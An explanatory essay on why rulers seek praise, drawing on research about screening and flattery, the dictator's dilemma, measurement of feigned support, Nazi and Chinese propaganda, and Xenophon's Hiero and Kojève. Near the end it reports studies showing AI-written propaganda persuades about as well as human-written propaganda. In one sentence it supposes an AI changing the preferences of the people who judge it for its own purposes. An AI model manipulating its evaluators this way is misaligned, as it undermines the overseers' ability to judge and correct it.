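Rulers go to great trouble to get forced praise, even though it reveals little about what people think. Vanity is the obvious explanation, but political scientists have proposed others that would apply even to a ruler with no approval drive.

Crabtree, Kern and Siegel (2020), in *Cults of personality, preference falsification, and the dictator's dilemma*, treat extravagant praise as a way for a ruler to choose staff. In their screening model, false praise is unpleasant to give, but less so for loyal people, who are closer to believing it, and for people with few scruples, who don't mind lying. The ruler can therefore learn something from who is willing to give it.

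For example, suppose a ruler wants his officials to declare that he is the nation's greatest poet. Anton is loyal and unscrupulous, so his reluctance to say it is only 1, measured on the same scale as the reward. Boris is unscrupulous but not loyal, and his reluctance is 3. Clara is neither unscrupulous nor loyal, and hers is 8. If the reward is a promotion worth 2, only Anton will say it. If the promotion is worth 5, Boris will say it as well. A ruler looking for a secret police chief who is both ruthless and loyal can offer the smaller reward and appoint the man who comes forward. He can do this without learning anything about his poetry or his popularity.

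Crabtree and colleagues show that praise can help a dictator make better appointments in many circumstances. It works best when the traits that make praising easy are also the traits he wants. This limits its usefulness, because someone who will say anything may also take bribes or join a coup.

The method works worse if the ruler enjoys the praise. Suppose he likes hearing about his poetry so much that he raises the reward to 10. Now Anton, Boris and Clara all call him a great poet, and he can no longer tell them apart. In the model, the ruler cares only about what the praise reveals, and Crabtree and colleagues stress that dictators must not believe their own propaganda. An approval drive makes this harder, because it gives him a reason to reward Boris for a pleasant evening when it would be more useful to notice that Boris is the sort of man who lies easily.

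Praise also becomes a weaker test with repetition. Once officials have been calling the ruler a great poet for a year, it is less embarrassing to say. If the embarrassment halves for everyone, Boris's falls to 1.5. The promotion is worth 2 to him, so he will now praise the ruler too, and the ruler can't tell him from Anton. The ruler has to ask for something more absurd, perhaps that officials call him the greatest poet who ever lived. This is why dictators in the screening model need increasingly extreme acts.

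The political scientist Xavier Márquez named this escalation flattery inflation, and his explanation puts more weight on competition between the flatterers. As Farrell (2025) explains it in *Flattery inflation*, grotesque praise is a convincing sign of loyalty because people lose their peers' respect by giving it. Once one official has humiliated himself, the next has to go further to stand out. Under Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic, everyone knew that painters who flattered him did well. Abusive anonymous letters, some of which Trujillo wrote himself, targeted newspaper columnists who failed to mention his achievements. Comparisons between Trujillo and God became quite common.

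Some of the most entertaining examples may not be true. Farrell repeats a report from Márquez that courtiers credited Kim Jong-il of North Korea with teleportation, but in an interview with Márquez published by Victoria University of Wellington, the story is about Kim's father. According to the interview, foreigners may also invent such stories to make a leader look ridiculous.

Márquez thinks praise can also keep a ruler's opponents from organising, even when it doesn't show the ruler who is loyal. If the ten people in the room only had to keep quiet, they might guess one another's feelings from a sigh or a raised eyebrow. If they all have to cheer, each of them sees nine people cheering. Soviet transcripts recorded "stormy and prolonged applause" after speeches, and Márquez says this really happened, because nobody wanted to be the first to stop. The first to stop would have been the person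 with threshold 0, and everyone would have seen who it was.

This explanation seems to fit Stalin better than screening does. He had worked with the other leading Bolsheviks for years and knew from their conduct in the 1920s and 1930s how ruthless they were. One of them, Lazar Kaganovich, coined the word "Stalinism" and seems to have been genuinely in awe of him. Stalin could learn little more about the rest from their compliments. But when they all publicly ranked him above themselves, it became harder for a few of them to unite against him.

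Lin Biao was among Mao Zedong's most active promoters in the 1960s, though he apparently had no illusions about Mao. Mao remained suspicious of his promoters' motives. According to the Wellington interview, Mao once advised Ho Chi Minh not to trust people who told him "Long live Ho Chi Minh".

Official praise in Syria under Hafez al-Assad presented him as, among other things, the country's premier pharmacist. In *Ambiguities of Domination*, Lisa Wedeen argued that the regime needed Syrians to act "as if" they revered him, not to believe such claims. Anyone who repeated the line about the pharmacist showed the neighbours that he would obey, and in a small way helped to make them obey too. A sensible compliment would have worked less well, since people might have repeated it because they agreed.

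When a ruler uses praise for screening, as with the bad poems, he learns something only if someone like Clara refuses. But the displays of obedience that Wedeen describes are most intimidating when nobody refuses. So if every official and schoolchild in a country recites the same praise, the ruler probably learns little about any of them, but he may be much harder to overthrow.

### Do rulers want pleasure or security?

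A ruler who doesn't care about praise could still use it to choose officials and discourage plotters, so ten thousand statues of a man are weak evidence that he is vain. To find out what he wants, one has to look for cases where wanting praise and wanting to stay in power would lead him to do different things.

While Nero was competing in Greece, his freedman Helius warned him that Rome needed his attention. Nero replied that Helius should instead hope he would come back worthy of Nero, and he stayed. Suetonius says that Nero was terribly nervous before the contests. He addressed the judges with great respect, and when he dropped his sceptre during a tragedy, he feared they would disqualify him. Tacitus reports that when the Senate offered him the singing prize at Rome in advance, he refused and said he would compete on equal terms.

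It is hard to see how any of this made Nero safer. An emperor who only needed a display of obedience could have skipped the lead plate and accepted the prize. But the evidence is mixed. Tacitus thought Nero's nervousness at Rome was an act. Nero also bribed some of his rivals and had the statues of earlier winners dragged away with hooks and thrown into privies, which suggests that he wasn't relying on his voice alone.

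Praise can discourage plotters only if they hear it, as they might in a stadium but not at a private dinner. Nero invited Greek envoys to his table, sang for them, and was delighted by their applause. A ruler who wants compliments in private may still be testing his guests, but pleasure is the simpler explanation. Many rulers probably want praise both to discourage plotters and because they enjoy it, though the tyrant in Xenophon's dialogue *Hiero* complains that such praise gives him no joy.

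These explanations may not extend to elected leaders. Crabtree and colleagues confined their model to the inner circles of dictatorships. Farrell applies the idea of flattery inflation to Donald Trump's cabinet, and quotes the envoy Steve Witkoff, who told Trump at a meeting in August 2025 that he was the "single finest candidate" in the history of the Nobel Peace Prize. Márquez was more doubtful in the Wellington interview, which he gave before Trump's second term. He said flattery tends not to work in New Zealand because flatterers stand out where public debate is open. He also thought American political competition was healthy enough to keep devotion to Trump from becoming like devotion to Stalin.

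They may both be partly right. Where debate is open, people who praise a president extravagantly risk being laughed at, so he can better judge from their praise how far they have tied their careers to him. But praise can't hide how many opponents he has if they are free to criticise him on television and vote against him. Witkoff's remark is also weak evidence that praise has escalated. Showing that would require comparing what cabinet members said over several years and under other presidents.

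### The dictator's dilemma

Wintrobe argued that the repression a ruler uses to stay in power can also make him less safe, a problem known as the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear him, the less they tell him, and the less he knows about what they think and who might be plotting against him.

Gehlbach and colleagues accept that repression hides opinion, but they question whether it follows that more repressive rulers are less secure. Their model has a ruler and an opposition, neither of whom knows whether the ruler is popular. Let p be the probability that he is. A popular ruler always gets public support. An unpopular one gets it with probability q, which rises with repression because more people are afraid to be honest. After hearing praise, everybody should put the probability that he is popular at

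p / (p + (1 − p) × q).

The ruler then decides whether to mobilise his security forces. Mobilising keeps him safe but has a downside for him. If he doesn't mobilise, the opposition can challenge him, and it wins if he is unpopular. A challenge also has a downside for the opposition, so it attempts one only if he seems likely enough to be unpopular.

For example, let p be 40 percent, and let a challenge cost 30 percent of what power is worth. The opposition then stays at home unless it thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that the ruler is unpopular. Repressive regimes have their forces ready, so mobilising costs them less. With some illustrative values, the model gives these results when the public praises the ruler:

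| Repression | Chance that an unpopular ruler gets praise | Chance that a praised ruler is popular | Cost of mobilising, as a share of what power is worth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 77% | 80% | He doesn't mobilise, and nobody challenges him |
| Moderate | 50% | 57% | 50% | He doesn't mobilise, and the opposition challenges him |
| Severe | 90% | 43% | 10% | He mobilises, and nobody challenges him |

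Under mild repression, praise is believable enough to protect the ruler by itself. Under severe repression, praise is nearly worthless as evidence of support, but the ruler can send out troops as a precaution without giving up too much. A ruler whose repression is moderate is in the most danger. Mobilising troops would leave him with 50 percent of the value of power, and he has a 57 percent chance of surviving if he doesn't, so he takes the risk and loses power 43 percent of the time.

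Wintrobe was therefore right that repression makes praise less informative, but the most repressive ruler in the model isn't the most likely to fall. He protects himself by mobilising even when there may be no threat. The opposition's beliefs matter as much as his own, because praise that fooled only the ruler would not stop anybody from challenging him.

Gehlbach and colleagues compare Ceaușescu to the ruler in the middle who gambles and loses. The comparison is a little awkward because they also describe his regime as repressive, and in their model a sufficiently repressive ruler mobilises. One possible explanation is that a real ruler, unlike the one in the model, may not know exactly how little the praise is worth.

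Suppose the ruler of the severe regime has listened to flatterers for twenty years and believes people would praise an unpopular leader only 20 percent of the time, when the true figure is 90 percent. He hears the cheering, concludes he is probably popular, and leaves his troops in their barracks. The opposition doesn't share his mistake and challenges him. He thinks he is perfectly safe, but his chance of surviving is 43 percent. The flattered chief executives that Park and colleagues studied seem to have made a similar mistake.

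A ruler who understands the problem may be able to reduce it by holding an election he could lose. A fully rigged election would convince nobody, and an honest one would expose him if he were unpopular. Gehlbach and colleagues calculate the best compromise. In the moderate regime above, a popular ruler should always win, and an unpopular one should win about 57 percent of the time, for instance because officials have kept the strongest candidates off the ballot. A victory then implies a 70 percent chance that he is popular, which is just enough to keep the opposition at home. His overall chance of surviving rises from 57 to about 82 percent.

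This doesn't necessarily make life better for his subjects. A ruler who can win a credible election may choose more repression than before, although elections may lead him to choose less where a repressive state is easy to build. Ceaușescu couldn't win a credible election, because Romania's elections offered only candidates from an official national front. The argument is mathematical and uses no data, and its conclusions depend on assumptions such as that mobilising always works.

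### Estimating how much support is false

Researchers who study dictatorships, like dictators themselves, have trouble finding out what people really think. A person who is afraid to criticise the president in public may be just as afraid to do it on the phone to an interviewer. A list experiment is designed to avoid this problem by estimating how many people hold a view without any respondent having to reveal their own.

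The researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. They might give one group a list of three politicians and ask how many each person supports, but not which ones. The other group gets the same list with the president added. Suppose the average answer is 1.6 in the first group and 2.3 in the second. Because the groups are otherwise alike, the difference of 0.7 suggests that about 70 percent of people support the president. If 85 percent say they do when asked directly, roughly 15 percent of the population may be pretending.

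The privacy of the list makes its estimate less precise. With 1,000 people in each group, a direct question would typically be accurate to within two or three percentage points, while the list estimate could easily be off by eight. The list also fails to protect someone who supports none of the four politicians, because answering "zero" reveals that she doesn't support the president. If she is frightened she may say "one", and the estimate of his support will be too high. Researchers call this a floor effect, and they try to avoid it by including at least one name that almost everybody likes.

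Henry Hale studied how Vladimir Putin's popularity changed when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. He combined a list experiment with a nationally representative survey that questioned the same people before and after the annexation. He concluded that three quarters of those who rallied to Putin were, to at least some extent, feigning their support. They apparently did so because they thought support had become the respectable position, an impression that both television and social media encouraged. The pretence spread quickly as people took their cue from one another.

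That result applies only to people who changed their answer. If approval had risen from 60 to 80 percent, up to 15 of the 20 new points would be partly pretence, but we could infer nothing from it about the original 60.

In *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), Timothy Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues measured Putin's overall support. Their list experiments gave somewhat lower figures than direct questions, but still showed that a large majority of Russians supported him. The researchers concluded that most of his popularity was real. A later follow-up found a wider gap between the two methods, which, taken at face value, meant that more people had begun to pretend to support him.

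But Frye and colleagues had also run placebo lists, which add a name that nobody has a reason to lie about, and these underestimated support too. Respondents seem to count less carefully when a list is longer, so the method can make honest respondents look as if they are lying, an effect researchers call artificial deflation. After accounting for it, Frye and colleagues thought Putin was probably about as popular as ordinary polls suggested. Their finding doesn't explain how people came to support him, since someone who approves of him because the state controls what he sees on television still counts as a sincere supporter.

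Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) found a much larger gap in China, where nearly all their respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but far fewer did so in list experiments. They regard even the lower figure as a maximum, since some people may not have trusted the list to protect them. The Russian placebo results are a reason for caution about that claim, because artificial deflation would make the Party look less popular than it is. Distrust of the list would have the opposite effect, and both errors could occur in the same survey.

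## Propaganda that makes the praise sincere

Irina, the ministry clerk who disliked her ruler but praised him, might have admitted her dislike to a pollster she trusted. Suppose instead that every newspaper she has read since childhood has described the ruler's successes, and that she believes them. She praises him as often as before, but now she means it and would say the same to her sister.

Unlike flattery and threats, which change what people say about a ruler, successful propaganda changes what they think of him, so they praise him without further pressure. If he worried that the praise was false, he could hold a secret ballot and learn that his popularity was real. But he still wouldn't learn whether he deserved it, because the voters had formed their opinions from information he had chosen for them.

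### Hiding failures

A ruler can improve people's opinion of his performance by controlling what they learn about it. Suppose citizens think their president is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. The economy does well in 80 percent of years under a competent president and in 40 percent under an incompetent one. An honest report of a good year should raise their estimate of the chance that he is competent to 67 percent, and an honest report of a bad year should lower it to 25 percent.

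Now the president takes over the newspapers, which begin to report half of all bad years as good. When a bad year is reported as good, a reader who doesn't know this will put the chance that the president is competent at 67 percent, when it should be 25. A reader who knows how often the papers misreport bad years can work out that a competent president would now get a good report in 90 percent of years and an incompetent one in 70 percent, so a good report raises her estimate only to 56 percent.

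Even she can't fully correct for the censorship. With honest newspapers, her estimate over many such cases would average 42 percent for an incompetent president and 58 percent for a competent one. With the dishonest ones, the averages are 47 and 53 percent. Censorship therefore helps incompetent rulers partly at the expense of competent ones, and it helps them most with readers who underestimate it.

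German radio provides a rare chance to measure such effects because its political content changed abruptly twice in four years. Until 1929 it mostly carried culture and education. The democratic Weimar government then added political news slanted in its own favour and kept the Nazis and Communists off the air. In January 1933 Hitler became chancellor and gained control of the stations. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares places with better and worse reception, predicted from the position and power of the transmitters. It follows the same places from one election to the next, so permanent differences between, say, a port and a farming town can't explain the results.

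Radio reduced the Nazi vote while the Weimar government controlled broadcasting. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the party would have won 22.3 percent in September 1930 instead of 18.2. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasts, radio increased the party's vote. The Nazis won 43.9 percent, compared with an estimated 41.0 without radio. The difference is about a quarter of the party's gain since the previous November's election.

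By then the Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings. That violence surely affected the election, but it could explain the radio result only if it had increased more in places with good reception. The March 1933 vote comes fairly close to measuring approval of a ruler because Hitler was already chancellor, though people can vote for a party without admiring its leader. The 1930 result concerns the Nazis when they were still an opposition party.

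Later elections under Hitler reveal little about public opinion, so for the following years Adena and colleagues used other measures, including antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* and deportations of Jews before 1942, most of which followed denunciations by other Germans. On average, exposure to Nazi radio increased both. But a person might denounce a neighbour out of hatred or greed and care little for Hitler, so these figures measure participation in persecution more than approval of him.

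The broadcasts also had opposite effects in different places, which the averages hide. They were most effective where antisemitism had a long history, which Adena and colleagues judged partly by whether there had been pogroms during the Black Death of 1348–1350. Where people had lived beside a sizable Jewish community without such a history, the broadcasts reduced deportations and letters. If the radio had only let antisemites know that nobody would punish them, it might have had no effect in tolerant towns, but it shouldn't have made people there less willing to take part. At least some listeners must have changed their minds, in one direction or the other.

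### What children learn at school

Adults who hear propaganda on the radio have usually formed many of their opinions already, while children in a classroom have formed fewer and can't easily leave.

*Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) looked for the effects of Nazi schooling half a century after the regime fell. It used national surveys from 1996 and 2006, with 5,300 respondents in 264 towns and cities. Respondents were classed as committed antisemites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions about Jews. About 10 percent of those born in the 1930s met this definition, more than double the share among those born in the decade before or after. The rate among everyone born outside the 1930s was 3.6 percent, and the 1930s group's rate was 5.8 percentage points higher after adjustment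 for education and other characteristics.

People born in the 1920s had spent longer under Nazi instruction, and their average views of Jews were also unusually hostile. But the men among them were no more likely than other men to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth think the most fanatical had volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties, and so did not live to be surveyed. They found that fewer men of that generation survived in places with more antisemitic activity, which supports this explanation.

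They attribute the effect mainly to schools and youth organisations, by elimination. The numbers of radio subscribers, cinema seats and party members in a town didn't predict the size of the effect, whereas the schools and the Hitler Youth operated everywhere. This evidence is weaker than a direct comparison, which wasn't possible because the Nazi curriculum reached all German children. Children of the 1930s also lived through bombing and defeat, which might explain part of the effect. However, the effect was larger where antisemitic parties had done well between 1890 and 1912, which wartime hardship alone would not explain. Parents in those places may also have been teaching their children antisemitism at home.

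Radio mattered in one German study and not in the other, perhaps because Adena and colleagues measured how adults voted and behaved at the time, while Voigtländer and Voth measured what people who grew up under the Nazis believed sixty years later. A child who heard the message all day at school may have learned little more from hearing it again at home. Voigtländer and Voth studied hatred of a minority, not approval of Hitler, but their findings suggest that rulers can teach children opinions that last for the rest of their lives, especially if the people around them already share those opinions.

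Chinese provinces introduced new high-school politics textbooks in different years between 2004 and 2010, which allowed a cleaner test. The government openly intended the books to shape students' beliefs. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates, some of whom had used the old books and some the new.

Suppose one province switched textbooks in 2008 and another kept the old ones until 2010. In the first province, students who entered high school in 2008 trust officials 6 points more than those who entered in 2007. In the second, the 2008 entrants trust officials 2 points more. The estimated effect of the new textbook is the difference, 4 points. The subtraction removes permanent differences between the provinces and any change that affected students nationwide.

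The new books worked much as the government wanted. Students who had used them trusted officials more, thought bribery was less common, considered China more democratic and were warier of free markets. These shifts were around 10 to 20 percent of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical student past 4 to 8 of every 100 others when ranked by, for example, trust in officials.

Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, the share of people who adopt a view among those who wouldn't otherwise have held it. If 60 out of 100 students would have distrusted the courts, and 12 of them come to trust the courts because of the textbook, the rate is 20 percent. The median rate across questions was 8 percent, and more than a quarter of the questions had rates above 20 percent. Earlier research on the American channel Fox News had found rates of about 3 to 8 percent.

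However, the books failed to make students favour environmental protection, and their effects on national identity were too small to distinguish from chance. Students who had used them trusted banks, charities and people in general no more than other students did, so the reform hadn't simply made them more trusting.

Cantoni and colleagues doubt that the students had only learned what to say, partly because 65 percent of respondents rated their trust in local government at 3 or lower out of 5, an unlikely answer from someone trying to please the authorities. But the researchers avoided asking about the Communist Party or inviting direct criticism of China's leaders. The study therefore measured trust in officials and opinions about institutions. These are closer to approval of a ruler than antisemitism is, but we can't infer from them what the students thought of the president.

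It is also hard to say how much of this was manipulation. The word "election" appeared twice in the old textbook and 120 times in the new one, and students who had used the new one were more likely to know that China holds elections for village heads. Someone who learns a true fact and thinks better of the government as a result hasn't necessarily been fooled, though the government chose which facts went into the book.

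### Repetition and empty lectures

Repetition can make a claim seem truer without any new evidence. In a 1977 experiment by the psychologist Lynn Hasher and two colleagues, students rated plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart, and the repeated statements gradually seemed truer to them. A government that owns the television stations can repeat a claim far more often than that, though it can't make people pay attention.

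University students in China have to take political education courses over several semesters. *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), a post on Márquez's blog Abandoned Footnotes, describes a study of these courses by the political scientist Haifeng Huang. Only 8 percent of the students said they studied for the courses even somewhat actively. Those who remembered more of the material were no more satisfied with the government, but they were less willing to take part in dissent. Huang thinks the courses had convinced them that the government was strong, but not that it was good.

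Márquez likes this explanation but admits that it isn't clear how the students would have reached that conclusion. They may have reasoned that a government able to make everyone sit through such boring lectures must be powerful. Or the students who remembered most may have already been better at judging the government's strength. Huang adjusted for their academic standing, but how much they remembered wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences between the students could explain the result.

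His results seem to conflict with those of Cantoni and colleagues, who found that political education does persuade. They could both be right if high-school students took the politics textbook more seriously, and learned more from it, because they needed it for the university entrance exam. The comparisons also differ. Huang compared students who had all taken the courses, while Cantoni and colleagues compared students who had used different books for reasons beyond their control. The textbook study is therefore better evidence about persuasion.

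Márquez connects Huang's idea to an essay by the French historian Paul Veyne about Trajan's Column in Rome. A carved frieze of 184 scenes from the emperor's conquest of Dacia winds up the thirty-metre column, but nobody on the ground can make out anything above the first two turns. Veyne thought this didn't matter, because the column was meant to express Trajan's greatness through its excess. He compared it to the loudspeakers in the streets of an authoritarian country, whose presence everywhere matters more than what they broadcast.

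This sort of propaganda may bring a ruler obedience but not sincere praise. In that respect it is closer to the compulsory tributes to Assad's pharmaceutical knowledge than to the German radio broadcasts.

### A poem for Xi Jinping

Crude propaganda can also make people think less of the ruler it celebrates. *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (Huang, 2018) reports an online experiment from April 2016 that randomly assigned 598 Chinese participants to four groups. The first group read an extravagant poem about the sight of General Secretary Xi Jinping's back, written by an editor at the official Xinhua news agency, and saw a photograph of a slogan pledging a television network's absolute loyalty to the Party. The second read a state-media attack on Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon who had criticised the government. The third read a report that 95 percent of overseas viewers were satisfied with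 a New Year television gala that audiences in China had widely ridiculed. The fourth read no propaganda.

Huang then asked all of them about their country, their government and their willingness to join a "collective walk", a common code word for a protest. On a scale of 0 to 100, the poem lowered people's opinion of the government by 8.6 points compared with the group that read nothing, and raised their interest in moving abroad by 6.1. It also lowered their willingness to protest by 6.7 points, though that estimate is less certain. Across the three propaganda groups combined, willingness to protest was 6.9 points lower. No subgroup liked the regime better after reading the material, not even participants who had said beforehand that China needs a strong government.

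The report about the gala had no detectable effect on opinion, perhaps because its language was blander, but it too seems to have made people less willing to protest. Huang argues that a government shows its power when it can publish an obvious exaggeration without anyone objecting.

The experiment comes closer than the textbook study to measuring approval of a regime, though it didn't ask about Xi himself. It also measured opinions minutes after people had read one item, so it can't show what years of such poems would do. The protest result is harder to interpret, because a reminder of the state's power may only have made people less frank in the survey.

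Huang suggests two reasons why officials produce so much crude propaganda even if it lowers the regime's standing. A government may want its immediate deterrent effect, especially when the economy is slowing, and lower-level bureaucrats find it easier to produce than something persuasive. Flattery may be another reason. An editor who writes a love poem to the head of the Party may be writing mainly to please him, because the leader's good opinion could make the editor's career. If the leader likes the poem, the editor benefits even if it puts off several million other readers.

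### Rulers who want to be popular

The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argue that many recent autocrats have understood these problems and changed their methods. Dictators such as Stalin and Mao relied on mass violence and an official ideology. Their 2015 paper *How Modern Dictators Survive* describes a newer type of dictator, who keeps power by convincing the public that he is competent. He holds elections, tolerates a few small opposition newspapers and tries to be genuinely popular.

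Their model resembles the example of the president and the newspapers, but adds an educated elite who know whether the ruler is competent. Ordinary citizens judge him by their standard of living, by state propaganda and by what the elite publish. He can pay the elite to keep quiet, censor them, or spend money on better propaganda and on police. But he has to raise the money through taxes, which make people poorer and so make him look less competent. An incompetent ruler can survive in the model as long as the economy doesn't suffer too large a shock, and his reputation may even improve with time. He uses force against ordinary citizens only when the other methods are no longer enough.

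*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) offers some evidence that this has happened. Autocrats who took power in recent decades have, on the whole, held fewer political prisoners and killed fewer opponents than earlier ones. They also talk more like elected politicians, making fewer threats and saying more about the economy and public services. This shows that their methods have changed, but it doesn't establish that their subjects have come to admire them sincerely. A ruler may kill fewer people because foreign governments would punish him, or because surveillance makes killing unnecessary. The change can also be reversed. Huang chose 2016 for his experiment because China's government had recently returned to older, cruder propaganda after complaining that its previous efforts were too weak.

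A ruler who hides failures also risks losing the public's trust in anything he says. *Study*, an account of Huang's research from his university, UC Merced, reports that information control often makes people mistrust the government and turn to less reliable sources. Huang found that rumours hostile to the government lowered trust in it, and that official rebuttals usually did little to restore that trust, presumably even when the rebuttals were true.

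Subtle propaganda used to require skilled writers, but language models have made it much cheaper. Josh Goldstein and colleagues, in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), showed Americans either articles from real foreign propaganda campaigns or articles on the same themes by GPT-3, a model from 2020. About 24 percent of people who read no article agreed with the main claims, compared with about 47 percent of those who read the originals and 44 percent of those who read GPT-3's versions. Morgan Wack and colleagues, in *Generative propaganda* (2025), studied a website with Russian ties that had switched to AI. After the switch, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and in a survey experiment the new articles were about as persuasive as the old ones.

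Neither study measured approval of a ruler, and the agreement people express right after reading a claim may fade. GPT-3 is far weaker than today's models, so the first result probably understates what a government could now do. In both studies people chose the message and the AI only wrote it, unlike a case where an AI changes the preferences of the people who judge it for its own purposes.

### Does the ruler believe it too?

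A ruler who deceives the public may end up deceiving himself, for example when people repeat his claims back to him. Suppose the president with the dishonest newspapers meets voters who sincerely tell him that the economy is doing well. If he remembers what his censors removed, he can discount this. But if he has delegated the censorship and reads the same newspapers, he may take the voters' belief in his claims as confirmation. Testing their sincerity would only make the mistake worse, because they believe what they are saying.

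He might also convince himself before anybody else responds. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others, since someone who believes a falsehood doesn't show the signs of lying. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this idea in *Deception and self-deception* (2019). Participants took a difficult reasoning test. The experimenters then told half of them that they could later earn money by convincing other people, face to face, that they had done well. Before these conversations, all the participants privately estimated their performance. Those who expected to persuade others were more overconfident than the rest.

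Schwardmann and van der Weele also tested whether the overconfidence that came from a motive to persuade made people more convincing. They gave participants partly random feedback on their performance, so that some became more confident than others through luck alone. Those who became more confident were more persuasive in the conversations that followed.

This is good evidence for one part of the process, because chance determined who expected to persuade and who got encouraging feedback, but it is far from being evidence about rulers. The participants misjudged a single test score for about an hour, whereas a ruler would have to misjudge years of government with ministers and statistics at hand. They also had to persuade their audience face to face. A ruler can leave that to a press office, in which case the press officers might be the ones who deceive themselves. And the participants got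 no feedback from their audience, so the experiment can't show whether a ruler becomes more convinced each time a crowd believes him.

In August 1933 Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, claimed that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. Adena and colleagues estimate that the party would still have won 41 percent of the vote that March without it. Hitler had also become chancellor before the Nazis controlled any stations. Goebbels may have believed his claim, but he made it at a radio exhibition, and a propaganda minister has reason to tell people that propaganda works.

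## Whether praise still pleases someone who controls it

A ruler can buy praise, compel it, or mislead people until they give it willingly. Philosophers have long argued that he gains little by doing so, because praise is worth having only when the person giving it could have kept quiet or said something rude. If they are right, people who manufacture approval will be disappointed and may stop, which partly limits the problem.

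### Hiero's complaint

In *Hiero*, a dialogue by the Greek writer Xenophon, a tyrant makes this argument himself. Xenophon imagines a conversation around 474 BC between Hiero, the ruler of Syracuse, and the poet Simonides, who wants to know whether tyrants enjoy life more than ordinary people do. Simonides thinks they must, because everyone around a tyrant praises whatever he does and nobody insults him to his face. Hiero replies that silence is no comfort when he knows the silent people wish him ill, and that he gets no pleasure from compliments he suspects are flattery. Simonides agrees at once that praise is sweetest when it comes from people who are completely free.

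Hiero thinks affection has the same problem. An ordinary man can take a kindness from someone he loves as a sign that she loves him, because nothing forced her to do it. A tyrant can't, because frightened people imitate affection as well as they can, and those who make the greatest show of loving him are often the ones plotting against him. Hiero calls the tributes a tyrant receives "acts of slavery". His subjects stand up when he comes in and step aside for him in the street, but not out of respect, and they give him large presents even if they hate him, especially when they are most afraid.

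Hiero has several complaints, and they would need different cures. When he can't tell whether praise is sincere, a reliable secret ballot might settle the question, but when he knows it isn't, a ballot would only confirm that. He also complains of having too much of everything. He says that a man who eats a banquet every day has no feast days to look forward to, and that the more dishes there are on the table, the sooner he is full. Even sincere praise could stop pleasing him in the same way, much as some of Olds's rats apparently had enough of the lever after about a thousand presses.

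He also says that an athlete takes no pleasure in beating amateurs but is upset when a real rival beats him, and that a tyrant likewise compares his wealth with that of other tyrants. If the same is true of praise, the opinions a ruler cares about most may belong to the few people he can't control. A dictator whose whole country calls him a genius might still be hurt by a foreign president's joke about him.

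Hiero complicates the argument when he says that taking something from an *enemy* against his will would be a great pleasure. A ruler who makes an old critic recite an ode to him may enjoy it very much, especially because the critic hates every line. But that would be the pleasure of winning, which fits Byrnes's suggestion that annoying an enemy is rewarding. So a ruler who visibly enjoys forced praise isn't necessarily satisfying a wish for approval.

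Hiero also has a reason to make his position sound unenviable, because he says that tyrants fear wise men and he is talking to one. When Simonides asks why no tyrant ever gives up power, Hiero answers that he could never repay all the people he has robbed or give back the lives he has taken. That may explain why he stays, but not why so many other people want to be tyrants. Xenophon invented the conversation and had never been a tyrant, so it isn't first-hand evidence of how one feels.

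Simonides advises Hiero to earn people's affection. Hiero should use his mercenaries to protect the citizens, spend his money on the city instead of the palace, and stop entering chariot races against private citizens, who will envy him if he wins and laugh at him if he loses. If he makes Syracuse happier than other cities, people will adore him without being forced.

This is mostly good advice, but some of it is closer to image management. Simonides tells Hiero to hand out prizes himself and leave punishments to others, so that the citizens will blame someone else for the fines. He also says that people enjoy a greeting, a compliment or a sickbed visit more when it comes from a ruler, and that half a gift from a ruler earns more thanks than a whole one from a commoner. The gratitude is sincere but greater than the conduct deserves, so a ruler who followed the advice could enjoy real affection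 and still overestimate how good he was.

### The master who wins and isn't satisfied

The German philosopher Hegel described another way controlled approval can fail in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). The best-known version today comes from Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s. Kojève thought that desiring other people's desire is what makes people human. In *An Introduction to the Reading of Hegel* (Kojève, 1969), he explains this as wanting another person to recognise "my value as his value".

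In the story, two people meet, and each wants to be recognised by the other without recognising him in return. *Introduction To the Reading of Alexandre Kojève* explains that they fight for prestige alone. The one willing to risk his life becomes the master. The other is afraid to die, so he gives in, acknowledges the winner and becomes his slave. The master now has the recognition he fought for, but from a man he regards as little better than a tool. According to Frost (2023), in *Global Governance and Justice*, Kojève held that the slave's recognition can't satisfy the master because the master doesn't recognise the slave's dignity.

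The master's problem is different from Hiero's. A mind-reading device might cheer Hiero up if it showed that some of his courtiers really liked him. It wouldn't help the master, because his trouble remains even if the slave admires him sincerely. A violinist who believes her audience is tone-deaf might be in a similar position. She doesn't doubt that they loved the concert, but she doesn't think their opinion is worth much.

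The slave does better in the end. Frost explains that, for Kojève, the things the slave makes gradually become objective confirmation of his own worth. A well-built table, for example, is evidence of his skill whether or not the master praises it.

Kojève later applied these ideas to Hiero in a long review of *On Tyranny*, the political philosopher Leo Strauss's 1948 study of Xenophon's dialogue, and Strauss wrote a reply. Kojève thought that Xenophon had been imprecise and that a tyrant really wants recognition, which doesn't require anyone to love him or even require him to be happy. Recognition counts only if it comes from people he recognises in return, so an ambitious ruler needs more such people. Kojève therefore expected such rulers to free slaves, emancipate women and make children less dependent on their families. He thought a ruler would be fully satisfied only at the head of a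 state that included all of humanity as equals.

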